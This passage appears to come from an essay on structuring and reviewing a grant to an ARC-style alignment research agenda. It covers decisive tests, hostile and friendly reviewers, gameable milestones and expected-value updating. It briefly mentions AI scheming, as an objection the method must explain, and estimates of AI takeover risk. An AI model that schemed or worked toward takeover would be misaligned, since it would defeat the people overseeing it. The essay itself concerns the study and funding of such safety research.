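| Developers will use it | Ask engineers at two companies how fast and accurate it must be |

### The cheapest decisive test

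A test is decisive if a failure would make the funder seriously consider stopping. When several tests are decisive, the cheapest should usually come first. Suppose one test costs £0.5m and another £1.5m, the team has a 78% chance of failing each one, and any failure ends the project. Starting with the cheaper test costs £0.83m on average, compared with £1.61m for the reverse order.

The imaginary team's first test covers the top three assumptions in the table. After three months, the team must estimate the accuracy of ten small trained networks from their weights, within a stated error and using no more computation than the training did. A hostile reviewer trains the networks and keeps the true accuracies secret.

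Sometimes a check can take even less work. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who entered ARC's 2026 estimation contest, describes a team that replaced the approximations in its own method with the true values. Even with those values, the standard formulas would have come only about fifth in the first phase. The team therefore knew that better approximations could not win before anyone had spent months looking for them. This check works only where somebody can find the true values, which is another reason to start with small networks.

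### Money without deliverables

The funder reserves £400,000 of the £2m for work without deliverables, the same one-fifth share that ARC reserved for ideas in its contest. The researchers decide how to spend the money and afterwards write a few pages on what they tried. Reviewers don't count this work for or against the team.

The reserve gives somebody time to notice that the team is asking the wrong question, but it leaves less money for the milestones.

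If the funder ends the project, it still pays £100,000 for three months of writing up. The Alignment Research Center welcomed negative results when it offered prizes for ideas in its contest. A funder should want them too, because a clear account of a failed approach could save the next team a year.

### Friendly and hostile reviewers

The funder starts by naming four reviewers, two who think the approach is promising and two who have publicly argued against it. The discussion of David Matolcsi's critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, shows what a hostile reviewer can contribute to an agenda like ARC's. One objection there is that the method must reliably explain scheming, which doesn't improve the model's performance, without wasting effort on all the other details that don't improve it either. In 2026 someone from ARC replied that its answers had become clearer and bolder, though perhaps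 no more comforting.

The hostile reviewers choose the test cases, because someone who can raise such an objection can also design a test that the team might fail. To keep them from choosing impossible cases, the friendly reviewers must agree beforehand that a sound method should usually pass the test. If the team fails, the friendly reviewers also make the best case for continuing. None of the four can change the pass mark once the test has begun.

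Reviewers should disclose their ties along with their opinions. Christiano, who heads ARC, recently joined OpenAI's board, according to Patel. OpenAI has given £5.6m to the Alignment Project, one of ARC's funders. Such connections are normal in a small field, but a funder should know about them before treating two favourable opinions as independent.

### Forecasts before each review

A week before each review, the reviewers and the team separately write down three numbers: the chance that this team will pass, how often a sound agenda would pass the same test, and how often an unsound one would. A sound agenda is one that, if funded, would produce a usable result in time in a hard world.

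The estimate for sound agendas is especially important because, after a failure, the project's supporters will be tempted to say that the test was harder than it looked. They may be right, but the funder should know how hard they expected the test to be before they saw the result.

The funder can also ask several AI models for forecasts, which costs almost nothing. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) quotes an unnamed commenter who considers AI superhuman at forecasting, but this is weak evidence, and the comment was about the risk of a crash in AI companies' value, not about research. The funder can compare the models' record with the reviewers'. Three or four reviews are too few for this comparison, so the models and reviewers should also predict smaller events, such as whether the team will prove a particular lemma by March.

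### Reviews triggered by events

The plan has reviews after 3, 9 and 15 months. The funder also holds one within 30 days of any of these events:

| Event | What the funder reconsiders |
|---|---|
| A public AI model reproduces the team's last three months of work within a week | Whether to pay for more computing and fewer people |
| A new model passes a stated score on a test of AI research ability | Whether the result can still arrive in time |
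| Companies or governments agree on a slowdown of at least a year | Whether to attempt something slower and deeper |
| Existing alignment methods clearly fail on a new model | The chance that alignment is hard |
| Somebody disproves one of the listed assumptions | Whether to stop at once |

The first event may well happen within the plan's fifteen months. ARC is already looking for someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible.

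A jump in AI capability can change the decision even if the research is going well. Suppose the team had a 5% chance of a usable result in time, but after the jump a third of those successes would come too late. The chance falls to 3.3%. A slowdown could raise it again, but Christiano thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not delay uncontrollable AI by four years.

Between reviews the funder cannot cut the money. Otherwise, every new model would make the researchers worry about their jobs.

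### Four sample milestones

| Milestone | Due | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise definition of "explanation" | Month 6 | It sorts 20 agreed examples correctly, and three paid critics find no counterexample in six weeks | A critic finds a counterexample that the team cannot fix without getting an agreed example wrong |
| A theorem in a simplified case | Month 9 | The method provably beats sampling on trained networks with one hidden layer, and a proof checker or two outside specialists accept the proof | The proof has a gap that the team cannot close in 60 days, or its conditions exclude every network that anyone has trained |
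| A prediction about real networks | Month 12 | On 30 networks that do a practical task, the average error is at most half that of the best simple baseline | The error is larger, or does not grow when reviewers remove the supposed explanation |
| Use by an outside team | Month 15 | Engineers elsewhere apply the method without help and find a planted fault that their usual tests missed | They cannot run it, or it finds only what their usual tests find |

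A team could meet any of these without real progress, so the funder should look for the loopholes before it signs.

**The definition** might survive criticism because it is too narrow to matter, or because the critics hardly tried. An example from Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center would make a good test case. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score for all numbers up to about a billion. If 1,000 tested numbers give a total of 40, a sampling method divides 40 by 1,000, while a mechanistic one divides it by a billion because it treats the untested numbers as averaging zero. The two methods differ only in the divisor, so a loose definition could easily confuse them.

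The funder pays the critics for each valid counterexample to give them a reason to look. It also gives them an older definition with a known flaw, without telling them it is flawed. If they miss that flaw, their failure to find one in the new definition is only weak evidence that the new definition is sound.

**The theorem** might be true only because the team simplified away the hard part of the problem. ARC's theorem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, for example, gives no minimum network width for the method to beat sampling. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when there were two hidden layers, but the most detailed version did worse than sampling when there were eight.

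The paper also reports an experiment that any funder could ask for. The theory had led ARC to add two corrections to its method. When ARC removed them, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider, as the theory predicted. The imaginary team must run the same kind of test and state in advance the network size at which its method will stop working.

**The prediction** is the easiest milestone to game, as ARC's contest showed. Two teams found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times as good, according to jamesrahenry, but nobody could explain why, so the score improved without any gain in understanding. Another team found that the central part of its program used 61% of the computation and contributed nothing.

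A weak baseline also makes success easy. For very rare events, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. In ARC's tests, sampling became up to ten times as efficient when the inputs were spread more evenly than random draws. The imaginary team therefore has to beat ordinary sampling, evenly spread sampling and a constant guess, all with the same amount of computation. Beating ordinary sampling alone would not be new. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that methods using a network's weights had done so before ARC turned to simpler, random networks.

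Some contestants tuned their programs to the 50 public test networks, which happened to be unusually easy, even though the final ranking would exclude them. For the second phase, AIcrowd cut the daily limit on attempts from 50 to 10 and banned any computation that its meter could not count.

The hostile reviewers choose the test networks after the imaginary team has handed in its code, and the team gets only one attempt. If an unsound agenda has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, five independent attempts would give it a 67% chance of passing at least once.

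A harder version could use chess programs. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said a good explanation should predict how often one program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. Outsiders could easily check the prediction by running the games.

**Outside use** might only be a friendly laboratory running the method once as a favour, or a company adopting it for publicity. To guard against this, the funder chooses an outside team with no financial or personal ties to the researchers, and a third party plants the fault. Before using the method, the engineers write down what they would do without it. The best evidence would be that they still use the method six months after the funder stops paying for their time.

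### Updating the chance of success

Before the first test, the funder gives the team a 5% chance of a usable result in time, given a hard world. It expects a sound agenda to pass the test 60% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. With 1,000 such agendas, the numbers would be:

| Stage | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Passed the first test | 30 | 190 | 13.6% |
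| Passed a second, independent test too | 18 | 38 | 32% |
| Failed the first test | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

Even two passes leave the agenda more likely to be unsound than sound, because unsound agendas were so much more common at the start.

To decide whether to continue, the funder needs the other factors in the value formula. Suppose that the chance of a hard world is 30%, the chance that developers use the result is 50%, and success is worth £500m. Suppose also that the next £2m is the last the agenda needs, and that nothing is achieved without it. If p is the chance of a usable result, the expected benefit is

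30% × p × 50% × £500m = £75m × p

This equals £2m when p is 2.7%, the break-even chance. After a pass, the next £2m buys an expected benefit of £10.2m. After a failure, it buys £1.92m, slightly less than the £2m spent, so one failure ends the funding.

The £500m is the most the funder would pay for certain success, given what else it could do with the money, and is far below the value of preventing a catastrophe. In effect, the funder believes £2m spent elsewhere would buy a 0.4% chance of something equally good.

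The probabilities are within the range of Christiano's estimates, though perhaps too hopeful. The 30% is at the top of his range for the chance that existing methods break down, and the 5% is half the chance he gives ARC of reaching its most ambitious goals. Multiplying the plan's three probabilities gives a 0.75% chance of changing the outcome, while Christiano expects several years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.4 percentage points.

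### Why a small change reverses the decision

Suppose sound agendas pass the first test 50% of the time instead of 60%. Of the 50 sound agendas, 25 now fail instead of 20, while 760 unsound ones fail as before. An agenda that fails therefore still has a 3.2% chance of success, which is above the break-even chance, so its funding continues.

A failure counts against the team only to the extent that sound agendas rarely fail. Lowering their pass rate from 60% to 50% sounds like a small change, but it raises their failure rate by a quarter, from 40% to 50%. The chance of success after a failure rises by almost as much. Since that chance was only 4% short of the break-even value, a much smaller change would have been enough. So would a small change in any of the other assumptions:

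| Assumption | Value in the plan | Funding continues after a failure if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a usable result before the test | 5% | Above 5.2% |
| Sound agendas that pass | 60% | Below 58% |
| Unsound agendas that pass | 20% | Above 23% |
| Chance of a hard world | 30% | Above 31.2% |
| Chance that developers use the result | 50% | Above 52% |
| Value of success | £500m | Above £520m |
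| Remaining cost | £2m | Below £1.92m |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a hard world to within a percentage point or two. The two assumptions about the next £2m matter even more. If the agenda needed £4m to finish, the break-even chance would double to 5.3%. If AI researchers had a 1% chance of finishing the work without the grant, the team would need a 3.7% chance with it, because only the increase would be due to the grant.

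This also means the first test is worth very little as a reason to stop. Stopping when the team fails saves the funder about £77,000, and the team fails 78% of the time, so the average saving is about £60,000. If sound agendas passed the test 90% of the time, the average saving would be about £1.2m, because a failure would then leave only a 0.7% chance of success. The funder would do better to spend money on a more accurate test than on more precise estimates of everything else.

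The funder can also run a second test before it decides. Suppose this test examines a different assumption, is as accurate as the first and costs £0.25m, or about six weeks of the team's time. The table shows the expected gain from each choice after one failure.

| Choice after one failure | If sound agendas pass 60% of the time | If they pass 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | £0 | £0 |
| Spend the £2m | −£0.08m | £0.39m |
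| Run the second test, and spend the £2m only after a pass | £0.48m | £0.53m |

The second test is the best choice in both columns, so the funder no longer has to know which pass rate is right. A second failure would reduce the chance of success to 1.3% or 2.0%, both below the break-even chance. The funder can therefore write into the grant agreement from the start that one failure leads to another test and two failures end the project. The second test has to be ready before the first begins, because a team that has just failed will find it hard to agree on a fair one.
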